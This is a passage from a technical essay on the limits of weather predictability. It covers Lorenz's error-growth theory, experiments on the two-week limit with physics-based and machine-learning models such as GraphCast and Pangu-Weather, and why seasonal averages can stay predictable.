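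Shen and colleagues object that Lorenz's and Lilly's series describe different things. Lorenz added up the gaps between the saturation times of successive bands, and nobody has shown that these gaps are proportional to turnover times. The gaps in Lorenz's table also do not shrink by a constant factor, since the exponent that should be 2/3 throughout varies from 0.50 to 2.17. The series is therefore a plausible scaling argument, not a proof, and the factor of 2.7 is approximate.

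Their other objection is weaker. They show that the sum diverges if it includes one turnover time for every whole-number wavenumber instead of one for every doubling. But this allows as much time for error to pass from wavenumber 1,001 to 1,000 as the doubling sum allows from 2,000 to 1,000. Eddies of nearly equal size disturb one another directly, so there is no reason to count a full turnover time for each small step. Simulations of three-dimensional flow also point to a finite limit. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) reports that, ignoring the smallest eddies, which viscosity smooths out, a finer measurement grid extends the forecast only up to a maximum horizon.

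### From thunderstorms to the jet stream

Lorenz's model treats the atmosphere as a continuous range of eddy sizes. Meteorologists have since described how errors spread from small scales to large ones in three stages, each with different physics. Zhang and colleagues introduced this account in 2007, and Baumgart and colleagues tested it quantitatively in 2019. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) summarises the timings from the 2019 work.

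For about the first 12 hours, forecast errors grow mainly through convection. A small difference in temperature or humidity can decide where and when a thunderstorm forms. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses inside the storm, so two forecasts that put the storm in different places also put the heating in different places. The errors grow quickly but remain close to the storms.

Over the next 36 hours, air flowing out of the storm tops spreads the error through the upper troposphere, the top of the layer that contains most weather. The misplaced heating has upset the balance between pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation. Gravity waves, in which buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its original level, carry away part of the disturbance. The rest remains as an error in the balanced winds that circulate around highs and lows.

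From about the third day, the large-scale rotating flow amplifies this error. A slight shift in the jet stream moves and reshapes the troughs and ridges along it, and these displacements grow more slowly, at the pace of the large weather systems. Baumgart and colleagues confirmed the three-stage sequence but disagreed with the earlier account about which mechanisms dominate. Their model represented thunderstorms with a partly random formula instead of simulating each storm. But simulations that resolve the storms also show rapid early error growth from the release of heat.

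The timings agree well with the fast early error growth and later slowdown in Selz and Craig's ICON runs. Errors in forecasting thunderstorms can therefore grow to the size of the highs and lows on a weather map in only two or three days.

### The two-dimensional equation and the real spectrum

The main objection to the 1969 model is that its spectrum doesn't match its equation. Two-dimensional flow stirred at large scales produces a slope of −3, but Lorenz emphasised results for −5/3. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, adapted the model to the surface quasi-geostrophic equations, which describe rotating flow governed by temperature variations along a boundary such as the ground and produce a −5/3 spectrum. Predictability was limited with these equations but unlimited with the two-dimensional equation and its −3 spectrum. Durran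 and Gingrich also tried Lorenz's combination of the two-dimensional equation with a −5/3 spectrum, and found that errors climbed only slightly faster than in the surface equations. The slope matters much more than the choice of equation, so Lorenz's mismatch does not undermine his main conclusion.

The atmosphere's spectrum is a more serious problem for his numbers. Its slope steepens towards −3 above about 400 km, so the −5/3 series doesn't describe the final doublings, which supply most of the 16.8 days. Errors at those scales also grow by *baroclinic instability*, in which highs and lows draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. The 1969 model leaves this out. Durran and Gingrich cite a 2004 study by Tribbia and Baumhefner, in which the main effect of small-scale errors was to disturb the baroclinically unstable scales, where errors then grew rapidly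 by themselves.

Shen, Pielke and two colleagues describe in *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) how Lorenz returned to his 1969 model in 1984. He found that features between 625 and 1,250 km became unpredictable after a day and a half, much sooner than the growth rates in ECMWF's forecasts implied. When he introduced a gap in the spectrum, the same features were still moderately predictable at four days and became unpredictable only at six. Shen and his colleagues conclude that the 1969 model cannot establish two weeks as the atmosphere's intrinsic limit. That seems right about the two-week figure, but for a finite limit to exist, the spectrum only has to be shallow enough at its small-scale end.

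### A finite limit from well-behaved equations

A mathematical objection concerns the equations of two-dimensional viscous flow. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that they are *well-posed*, meaning that each starting state has exactly one future, which depends continuously on that state. In the form that Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, use,

error at time t ≤ L(T) × initial error, for every t up to T

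where L(T) is finite. To keep the error below ε until T, it is enough to make the initial error smaller than ε/L(T). This works for any T, whatever the spectrum, so the flow should be predictable indefinitely far ahead, contrary to Lorenz.

Leung and colleagues resolve the conflict by examining the size of L(T), which depends exponentially on the sum of the squared wind gradients over all scales of the flow. When the slope is shallower than −3, each finer band of eddies adds more to this sum than the band before. L(T) therefore grows exponentially as a model resolves finer eddies, and the initial error would have to shrink exponentially to compensate. Confining the error to smaller eddies shrinks it much more slowly, as a power of their size.

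L(T) stops growing only once the model resolves the eddies that viscosity smooths out, and weather models' grids are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse to do so. No forecaster can therefore achieve the indefinite predictability that the equations allow. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, likewise argue that the limit holds for errors that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the viscous eddies.

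The exact borderline is still in dispute. At a slope of −3, Leung and colleagues found slightly shorter saturation times at smaller scales, both in Lorenz's model and in five pairs of full two-dimensional simulations. This implies a finite limit on predictability, whereas Lorenz expected none, and they could not explain the disagreement. The dispute matters little for the atmosphere, where the slope at small scales is −5/3.

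Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite limit was a rigorous property of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. He linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem about whether these equations always have smooth, unique solutions. The practical argument about grid size doesn't depend on the answer.

### Butterflies and errors in the large scales

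It is doubtful whether a real butterfly could start this process. Pielke, Shen and Zeng, replying to Palmer in a letter in Physics Today, argue that it could not cause a distant tornado because molecular friction dominates at the scale of its wings. Valadão, Cencini and colleagues followed tiny local disturbances in a simple turbulence model in *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (2026). The disturbances lost energy at first, for widely varying lengths of time, but then began to grow, so early damping doesn't prove that a disturbance has no later effect. Lorenz left the question in his title unanswered and pointed out that a flap able to cause a tornado could equally well prevent one.

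Forecasters have a more practical reason to disregard butterflies. In a less well-known experiment from the 1969 paper, Lorenz put an initial error of the same absolute size at the largest scale instead of near the smallest, and predictability disappeared just as fast. Durran and Gingrich repeated the comparison and traced the result to error spreading from larger to smaller scales. With a −5/3 spectrum, a small error in the large scales quickly reaches the smallest eddies, saturates there and then spreads back to larger scales.

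Large scales contain far more energy than small ones, so a much smaller percentage error there can do as much damage to a forecast. Durran and Gingrich calculated that a 100% error in the energy at a wavelength of 10 km is equivalent to a 0.2% error at 400 km. They apply the same percentages to wind speeds, but energy depends on the square of speed, so the equivalent wind error at 400 km is closer to 5%. Even if butterflies everywhere flapped in coordination and produced a 100% error in the energy at 10 cm, an error of one part in a hundred billion at 400 km would match it.

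To see which errors matter in practice, Durran and Gingrich compared their simple model with 100-member ensembles for two winter storms on the US East Coast. The ensembles' initial uncertainty was greatest at the largest scales, and errors grew at many scales at once rather than spreading upward from smaller scales. The simple model reproduced this growth well, so they could use it to test the effect of removing parts of the initial error with little computation. Removing all error at wavelengths below 400 km made almost no difference after six hours. When they instead removed the error at wavelengths above 400 km, errors at 100 km took about three times as long to reach a third of saturation.

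These results concern the *practical limit*, the lead time at which skill disappears with current observations and models. They don't refute the intrinsic limit, which would remain even if forecasters knew the large scales perfectly. Lorenz drew a similar distinction in 1972, when he attributed the forecast errors of the time mainly to incomplete observations of the coarse structure and to imperfect models.

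Small features can also remain predictable for longer than the few hours implied by the 1969 model. Forecasters routinely issue 48-hour forecasts that include features about 10 km across. They rely on a 1985 proposal by Anthes and colleagues that small features are as predictable as whatever produces them, such as a mountain range or a large-scale front. Durran and Gingrich warn that this works only if the large-scale flow is represented accurately enough. In earlier work on snowstorms in the Pacific Northwest, Durran and other colleagues found that very small differences in that flow soon led to significant differences in where rain changed to snow.

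## Experiments on the two-week limit for weather

The theory of upscale error growth makes an intrinsic limit plausible but doesn't establish how many days ahead it lies. Researchers estimate the limit by starting a weather model from nearly identical states and measuring how long the forecasts take to separate. The first such experiments, in the 1960s, produced the familiar estimate of two weeks, and physics-based models still give similar figures. A recent experiment with a machine-learning model produced accurate single forecasts nearly twice as far ahead, but only by using information about the weather that followed.

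### The 1966 report and its five-day doubling time

The US National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966), written by a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". According to Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the panel extrapolated mainly from a global model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which small errors doubled in about five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate also depended on the size of the starting error.

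Other results from the 1960s pointed to longer limits. In one set of runs that the panel described, the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial disturbance. In a model by Joseph Smagorinsky, errors grew slowly for 30 days, then began to double every six or seven days. The panel recognised that the simulated flow was almost periodic for that first month, unlike the real atmosphere. A modeller at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) recalls, in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, showing Charney a run in which the error grew for 28 days before levelling off. In 1969 Smagorinsky put the limit at three weeks or more. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" but was reluctant to name a maximum.

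Shen and colleagues therefore propose the name "Predictability Limit Hypothesis". They compare the two-week figure to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They argue that both are reasonable extrapolations from experience, not laws of physics. They are right about where the two-week figure came from, but this doesn't mean that the true limit is longer. Errors grow faster in later models than in Mintz and Arakawa's, and Lorenz (1975) reported that errors in the newer global models generally doubled in two to four days.

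The 1966 figure still looks about right partly because starting errors have shrunk since the 1960s while estimates of how fast they grow have risen. In 2007–08, ECMWF forecasts started with an error of roughly 5% of saturation. From that starting error, Lorenz's error-growth equation gives nearly four weeks of skill with a doubling time of five days, but 13 days with his later estimate of 2.4 days.

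### How many days better starting data could add

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated how much further ahead forecasts could reach if forecasters knew the initial state far better. They compared runs of ECMWF's operational model, which had a 9 km grid, only with each other, so faults in the model cancelled out. For each of three start dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran two ten-member ensembles for 20 days. The starting states in the first ensemble differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and those in the second differed by a tenth of that.

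The differences between wind forecasts in the middle latitudes saturated after 10–12 days in the first ensemble and after 14–15 days in the second. A tenfold reduction in initial error therefore added three to five days. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a 20% reduction would add one day and a 50% reduction would add two.

In one example, the forecasts diverged completely. On 8 January 2016 most of northern Europe was more than 5 °C colder than normal, which a forecast started 15 days earlier did not predict. A second forecast, whose starting state differed from the first by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or a little above.

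In the low-error ensembles, differences first appeared where it was raining. Within three days they had spread around the mid-latitudes. Some moved with individual weather systems at 10–15 metres per second, while others travelled faster, at 25–30 metres per second, along chains of highs and lows. Errors saturated in less than three days at scales below 200 km, in less than five days below 400 km and in less than ten days below 1,000 km.

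To estimate the gain from even smaller initial errors, Zhang and colleagues fitted Dalcher and Kalnay's equation, interpreting its constant term s as the error arriving from small scales. On the fitted curve, shrinking the initial squared error to one ten-billionth of saturation gained only hours or even minutes over the low-error ensemble. But this result is partly built into the equation. Any positive s adds error even when there is none at the start, so the curve must reach saturation in a finite time. None of their runs had an initial error below a tenth of today's, so the runs did not test this part of the curve.

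They also tested whether a finer grid would change the result, but could run only one pair of ten-day forecasts. These used a US model with a 3 km grid, which simulates large thunderstorms directly instead of estimating their effects with a formula. The two forecasts separated at a rate well within the range of the ECMWF runs. Ten days is too short for errors at the largest scales to saturate, however, so this pair tests early error growth and not the two-week limit itself.

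Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, ran forecasts of 12 real cases, reducing the initial uncertainty in steps from its present size to 0.1% of that. They used ICON, the German physics-based model, on a 40 km grid, with a partly random formula to represent thunderstorms. Making the initial state nearly perfect extended forecast skill by four to five days, and a 90% reduction in the uncertainty gave nearly all of that gain.

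Errors grew mainly in the large-scale rotating winds when the uncertainty was above about 10% of its present size, while the storm-driven growth described in the previous section dominated at lower levels. The butterfly effect therefore has little influence on average forecasts today. Riemer said in Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024) that reaching the intrinsic limit would require reducing initial uncertainty by 80–90%.

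The length of that limit depends on the criterion. For their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with several versions of ICON and set the limit at the time when squared wind differences reached a quarter of their saturation value, which is when the typical difference reaches half of its own. This gave a limit of 12–13 days. Zhang and colleagues' 14–15 days is the time to full saturation.

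All these figures depend on the assumption that errors spread in the model as they do in the atmosphere, which can't be checked directly because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Zhang and colleagues thought that better models would probably contain more small-scale instabilities, which would make their own estimate somewhat optimistic.

### GraphCast forecasts optimised in hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenged the limit by looking for starting states that would have produced good forecasts. They used a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model, with a grid spacing of one degree (about 110 km at the equator). The ordinary starting states came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model.

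For each start time, Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast and measured its error against ERA5 every six hours. They then calculated how a slight change in each starting value would affect the total error, adjusted all the values in the direction that reduced it, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days of weather, then extended the period by three days and continued. Machine-learning models suit this method because software can trace an error back through every step of the forecast with a modest amount of computing.

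Researchers optimised the initial states of forecasts for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, to fit the following 14 days of weather. At ten days, the squared error was 86% lower on average than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states, so the typical error was 63% lower. The reductions in squared error ranged from 77% to 91%.

For 61 of the start dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the target to 32 days and used higher-precision arithmetic. These optimised forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at 5 days. The anomaly correlation of the 500-millibar height stayed above the conventional threshold of 0.6 until 27.5 days and remained statistically significant until day 33.

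Smoothing doesn't explain the result, because the optimised maps of most variables had nearly as much variability as ERA5. Twelve cases with MERRA-2, a separate reconstruction of past weather, gave similar improvements. The changes to the starting states were modest, typically altering the height of the 500-millibar level by about 5 m, which is comparable with ordinary uncertainty in the starting data.

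### What hindsight can and cannot show

The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for nearly four weeks from some starting states that are roughly within the normal range of observational error. But the only known way to find those states uses weather data from the same weeks, so nobody could have issued the optimised runs as forecasts.

Most of each correction is also specific to its date. Adding the average of all 732 corrections to the original states reduced the squared error by only 1–2%. For temperature, wind and height, the correlation between the corrections for different start times falls to about a third within 1.0 to 1.5 days.

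The corrections must also be extremely precise. Vonich and Hakim stopped most of their optimisations at 14 days because longer ones needed adjustments too fine for standard single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. No observing system measures the atmosphere nearly that precisely.

Finding an initial state that produces a perfect long-range forecast would not disprove the intrinsic limit. A flawless deterministic model with an exact initial state would forecast correctly at any range, whether or not the limit exists. Testing the limit requires measuring how forecasts improve as the initial error shrinks, as Selz and colleagues did. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they define predictability differently from earlier studies. In their definition, it ends at the lead time beyond which changing the initial state no longer reduces the error.

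Their argument against a two-week limit depends on GraphCast's grid being far too coarse to represent thunderstorms. They argue that if errors from storms ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state should allow such a model to follow the weather for four weeks. They infer that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

Chaos itself leaves this inference open to doubt. A tiny change today can grow into a large displacement of the jet stream next week. An optimiser given next week's weather can therefore choose a change that reproduces a displacement actually caused by thunderstorms in the meantime. For certain well-behaved chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that a path subject to small random disturbances stays close to some undisturbed path of the same system, a property called *shadowing*. The optimised GraphCast forecasts may be paths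 of this kind. Their squared error doubled only every 5.8 days for much of the first two weeks, while two ordinary GraphCast runs from nearly identical states separate with a doubling time of about one day. If the optimised states were merely more accurate, their errors should grow at closer to the ordinary rate.

### Why the gain shrank in a second model

If the optimised states were closer to the truth, they should also improve forecasts by other models. Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. The average reduction in squared error peaked at 21% at four days, and some forecasts got worse. GraphCast's 86% reduction was at ten days, so the two figures are not directly comparable. At four days GraphCast's reduction was 62%, so about a third of the gain carried over.

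Some of the loss has technical causes. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart and Pangu-Weather from only one, so half of the optimised information went unused. Pangu-Weather also doesn't take in vertical wind or precipitation, and its finer grid required interpolation. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the optimised states also contain corrections for GraphCast's faults, which don't help a model with different faults. They could not determine how much each cause contributed to the loss.

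In a 2024 study of the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, they had found comparable gains in both models at ten days and suggested that model error was not a critical part of the optimised state. The larger sample doesn't support that conclusion, and they changed their view.

Even the 21% may overstate how much closer the new states are to the truth. Both models learned from ERA5, so they may share some of its biases. A physics-based model would provide a more independent test, which Vonich and Hakim propose as future work.

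### Tiny perturbations in six machine-learning models

Vonich and Hakim's interpretation would be more convincing if machine-learning models represented the growth of tiny errors correctly, but in 2023 Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather did not. Each time they reduced the initial error, however small it already was, the forecast extended further, with no sign of a limit. For their 2026 runs with 0.1% perturbations in six models, described earlier, they chose 26 June 2021 as the start date because there were strong thunderstorms over North America.

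They looked for six features that the butterfly effect has in physics-based models. Errors should grow very fast at first, start at small scales and appear where it is raining. Their pattern should differ from that of ordinary forecast errors, and they should spread mainly through the outflow from storms. The gain in lead time should also level off as the initial error shrinks. ICON had all six features, at least roughly, even on an 80 km grid, but none of the machine-learning models had all six.

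The table shows the early growth and the apparent limit. The models normally run on graphics processors, but Selz and Craig repeated some experiments on ordinary processors to check for numerical noise.

| Model | Early burst, graphics processor | Early burst, ordinary processor | Apparent limit, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | none | none | none |
| Aurora | none | not run | none |
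| FourCastNet | weak | none | unclear |
| GenCast | weak | not run | unclear |
| NeuralGCM | yes | none | about 17 days |
| GraphCast | yes | reduced | about 15 days |

A real property of the atmosphere shouldn't depend on the type of processor. The differences in the noisy runs were also scattered fairly evenly over the map instead of clustering around rain. At small scales, the differences stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level at which physical errors would saturate. So neither GraphCast's apparent 15-day limit nor Pangu-Weather's lack of one is evidence about whether the atmosphere has an intrinsic limit.

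Selz and Craig attribute the missing effect to the training data, which are estimates of past weather with errors about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the experiment. A model trained to minimise its average error on such data should produce almost the same forecast from two nearly identical states, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The missing effect matters little for everyday forecasts, which start with errors much larger than those perturbations.

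One start date is a small sample, but each run covered the whole globe and so included both summer and winter weather. The differences between the models are also so large that the choice of date is unlikely to explain them.

### Training networks with and without the small scales

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested the training-data explanation directly. They suspected *coarse-graining*, the removal of small, fast motions or of whole variables from the data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 km, and developers often train on snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. Such data show little of how a single thunderstorm develops and decays.

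For a controlled test they used the two-scale Lorenz 96 model, which Lorenz devised in the 1990s to study how small scales affect large ones:

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + F − (hγ/β) Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −γβYᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − γYᵢ,ⱼ + (hγ/β)Xᵢ

The eight X's are large, slow variables arranged in a ring, like weather around a circle of latitude. Each is coupled to 32 small, fast Y's, which stand for processes such as convection, and h sets the strength of the coupling. The product terms let neighbouring variables affect one another, the terms −Xᵢ and −γYᵢ,ⱼ act as friction, and the constant F supplies energy. With β and γ both equal to 10, the Y's vary about ten times as fast as the X's.

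Hassanzadeh and colleagues generated a long run of this model and trained neural networks of identical design on different parts of it. Some learned from the X's alone and others from both X's and Y's. The training step was 36 minutes, three hours or six hours, using the usual conversion of one model time unit to five days. For each of the six combinations of variables and training step, they trained one network to predict the future and another to predict the past.

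The network trained on the least information made the best forecasts of the large scales. It was trained on the X's alone, at six-hour steps. After 4.5 days, the network trained on all the variables at the shortest step had about seven times as much error. Small errors grew rapidly in that network, as in the butterfly effect, and its Lyapunov exponents were close to those of the true system. In the network trained on the X's alone, small errors in the X's grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

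A network trained without the fast variables can learn only their average effect on the slow ones. It loses some information but avoids the fast variables' rapid error growth. A network that also forecasts the fast variables makes small errors in them, which soon spread to the slow variables. Shorter steps give errors more chances to accumulate, but the number of steps can't fully explain the difference, because even at the shortest step, the networks trained only on X's mostly behaved like the coarse one.

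The backward predictions support the same conclusion. Friction and mixing erase small differences as time runs forward, so tiny errors grow explosively when the equations are run backwards. Numerical solutions of Lorenz 96 blow up almost at once when run in reverse, and so did the backward predictions of the fully informed network. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted past weather with an anomaly correlation above 0.6 up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Hassanzadeh and colleagues infer that this network had learned a smoother and more nearly reversible system than the real atmosphere.

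They then looked for the same pattern in the official version of Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Run by itself, the 24-hour network kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.3 days, but the one-hour network did so for only 2.0 days. Small perturbations grew faster as the time step became shorter. In the one-hour network, they saturated at small scales first and then spread to larger ones, as Lorenz's 1969 theory predicts.

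The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 tests. The one-hour network needs 24 steps per forecast day, so its ordinary errors have many more chances to build up. Its developers intended the short-step networks only to fill in the hours between longer steps. The one-hour network also produced too much small-scale variation and became unstable near the poles, and its errors did not necessarily grow fastest where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in it. ERA5 lacks the smallest scales whatever the time step, so their Lorenz 96 results give little reason to expect the effect in a network trained on it.

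### Does the intrinsic limit survive?

Machine-learning models can be skilful without a realistic butterfly effect. This is consistent with the physics-based experiments, in which the growth of small-scale errors dominates only once initial errors have fallen to about a tenth of their present size. A model that omits this growth loses little skill when initial errors are as large as they are today. Its skill at ten days is therefore not evidence against a limit that would matter only with much more accurate starting data.

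Vonich and Hakim suggest that the omission may be correct, because large-scale errors in the starting data may control large-scale forecasts almost entirely. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In Lorenz 96, the small scales limit how far ahead the large scales can be predicted, because the equations couple them, but networks trained on coarse data don't show this limit. We therefore can't infer from a network's slow error growth that errors also grow slowly in the system it imitates.

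Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, and the evidence so far supports their view. In those models, the fast early growth of errors has an identifiable physical cause, the release of heat in clouds, and it appears in models with different equations and grids. Results differ among the machine-learning models, and some change depending on the processor used.

The existence of a limit is better established than its exact length. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments by Falko Judt and others, using physics-based models, in which errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Given these results and the 12 to 15 days from ICON and ECMWF's model, two weeks is a fair round figure for mid-latitude weather, with an uncertainty of at least several days.

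Single forecasts issued in real time would be strong evidence against the two-week limit if they regularly kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for three weeks or more. So would optimised starting states that kept most of their advantage in a physics-based model able to simulate thunderstorms, since corrections tailored to GraphCast should fail there. Vonich and Hakim cannot yet find such states in real time, and they have not tested theirs in a physics-based model.

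## Why coarse outcomes can stay predictable

In early December 2026, forecasters could predict a good deal about the Pacific Ocean in the following March, though nobody could forecast the weather for a particular day that month. In its *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization gave a probability of nearly 100% that El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific that returns every few years, would last through January–March 2027, and 80% for March–May.

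Small errors grow in the air above the Pacific as they do elsewhere, but a coarse outcome can still be predictable. This can happen if the system spends a fixed share of its time in each state over the long run, if averaging cancels much of the daily variation, if part of the system changes slowly, or if a known outside influence pushes the whole system one way.

### Fixed proportions in the logistic map

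In the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), individual values soon become unpredictable, but the long-run share of values in a given interval stays predictable. A computer working in double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so its first rounding error is around 10⁻¹⁶. The error doubles at each step on average and becomes as large as the range of x, from 0 to 1, after roughly 50 steps. By then, two programs that round differently give unrelated values. Yet from almost any starting value, the share of values below 1/4 approaches one third.

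A change of variable shows why. Write x = sin²(πθ/2), with θ between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²a cos²a = sin²2a, one step of the map becomes

θ → 2θ if θ ≤ 1/2

θ → 2 − 2θ if θ > 1/2

This rule stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back on itself. If many values of θ start out evenly spread, they stay evenly spread, because the values that land in any small interval come from two intervals, each half as long. Since x is below 1/4 exactly when θ is below 1/3, an even spread of θ puts one third of the x values below 1/4.

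A distribution that the rule leaves unchanged is an *invariant distribution*. In terms of x, this one has the density

p(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

so values near 0 and 1 are common and values near the middle are rarer. Stretching and folding also spreads any small group of starting values over the whole interval. For a system that mixes in this way, the ergodic theorem guarantees that almost every single run visits each region in the proportion given by the invariant distribution.

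The word "almost" is needed because a run that starts at exactly 3/4 stays there forever, so its share below 1/4 is zero. There are infinitely many such exceptions, but their total length within the interval is zero, so a starting value chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them.

Rough knowledge of the current value quickly becomes less useful. If a forecaster knows only that the current value is below 1/4, the next value has a 1/2 chance of also being below 1/4. Over the following four steps, the chance is 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and 11/32, approaching the 1/3 given by the invariant distribution. This distribution is the map's climatology, so a forecaster who uses it can be accurate about proportions at any lead time but has no skill in the sense defined earlier.

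### What averaging adds

Averaging shrinks unpredictable variation. In the logistic map, a single value typically lies 0.35 from the long-run mean of 0.5. Successive values are uncorrelated, so the average of 100 of them typically lies only 0.035 away. A forecaster who predicts 0.5 for that average will therefore have a tenth of the typical error for a single value, even a million steps ahead. But the climatological forecast is also 0.5, so the skill score relative to climatology is still zero.

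Averaging produces skill only if some predictable signal persists through the averaging period. Suppose that each day's temperature anomaly consists of a part that stays the same throughout the period, with typical size S, and a random daily part with typical size N. Over D independent days, the typical errors are

climatology: √(S² + N²/D)

a forecaster who knows the persistent part: N/√D

The table uses S = 0.5 °C and N = 3 °C.

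| Independent days averaged | Climatology's error | Error with the signal known | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 °C | 3.00 °C | 0.01 |
| 7 | 1.24 °C | 1.13 °C | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.74 °C | 0.55 °C | 0.26 |

A half-degree signal barely improves a forecast for a single day but is quite useful for forecasting a long average. With S = 0 the two error columns would be identical. Real forecasts gain less because warm and cold spells last several days, so a month contains far fewer than 30 independent days, and because forecasters never know the signal exactly.

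### Skill horizons by scale

Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher measured the effect of averaging in ECMWF's ensemble forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013. They defined the *forecast skill horizon* as the lead time at which the ensemble's probabilities stop being detectably better than climatology's. The table gives this horizon in days for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, as summarized in *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015). A > sign means that the forecasts still had skill at the longest lead time that could be checked.

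| Region and smallest scale kept | 40-minute average | 2-day average | 8-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Hemisphere, 170 km | 23 | 25 | >28 |
| Northern Hemisphere, 3,000 km | >32 | >31 | >28 |
| Southern Hemisphere, 170 km | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Southern Hemisphere, 3,000 km | 23 | 23.5 | >28 |
| Tropics, 170 km | 22 | 26 | >28 |
| Tropics, 3,000 km | 26.5 | 28 | >28 |

Buizza and colleagues conclude that averaging over time extends the forecast horizon more than smoothing over space. The figures support this for the Southern Hemisphere, where an eight-day average adds 8.5 days to the horizon for the finest maps, while smoothing to 3,000 km adds 6.5 days. For the Northern Hemisphere, the table doesn't show which helps more, because both changes push the horizon past the end of the forecasts.

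Even nearly instantaneous maps have skill horizons of more than two weeks. This is consistent with the limit discussed in the previous section, which concerns how long two single forecasts take to become unrelated, or nearly so. The skill horizon is a much less demanding measure, because any statistically detectable advantage over climatology counts, averaged over a hemisphere and a year of forecasts. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that skill near the horizon is very small and that few users could use it. They also found shorter horizons for conditions near the ground, and advise forecasters to look three or four weeks ahead only for broad features, such as a shift towards a warmer week.

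### Slow components and Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished two kinds of climate prediction that rely on different sources of information. A prediction of the *first kind* is about when particular states will occur, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the *second kind* is about how the statistics of the weather would differ under changed conditions, such as a doubled concentration of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide prediction becomes one of the first kind only if someone also predicts that the concentration will double.

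For predictions of the first kind, Lorenz shifted attention from how fast small errors grow to how slowly large errors approach saturation, which matters more for forecasts of a season or a century. The process that makes small errors grow in the atmosphere need not determine this later rate, because a slower process may keep errors below saturation for a long time.

Lorenz's main example was sea surface temperature, which affects the weather but changes more slowly. If different patterns of sea temperature bring different ranges of weather, forecasters can use the average weather for the present pattern instead of climatology. This gives them some skill for as long as they can predict the sea temperatures. Over moderate periods, they may need only to assume that the present pattern will persist. He expected average weather to differ much less between patterns than the weather varies within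 one, and thought the available records might be too short to reveal the difference.

Seasonal forecasts later showed that the difference was large enough to use. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, began issuing them in October 1997. Its forecasters first predicted sea temperatures, then ran several atmospheric models using those predictions. They did not start the models from the observed state of the atmosphere, because the earliest season they were predicting began three to four weeks later. Any skill in the models' output therefore had to come from the sea or from other slow influences.

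Barnston, Li and colleagues, in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, found modest skill on average over the globe. Skill was higher in the tropics than elsewhere, and higher for temperature than for rainfall. The regions and seasons with useful skill were mostly those that tropical sea temperatures are known to affect, especially in the Pacific.

Even with slow components, climate is predictable only a limited time ahead. Averaging a non-periodic series doesn't make it periodic, so Lorenz's 1963 argument applies to annual and ten-year means as well as to daily weather. But Lorenz pointed out that longer averages could be predictable further ahead. Annual means might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year means twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

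### Known outside forcing

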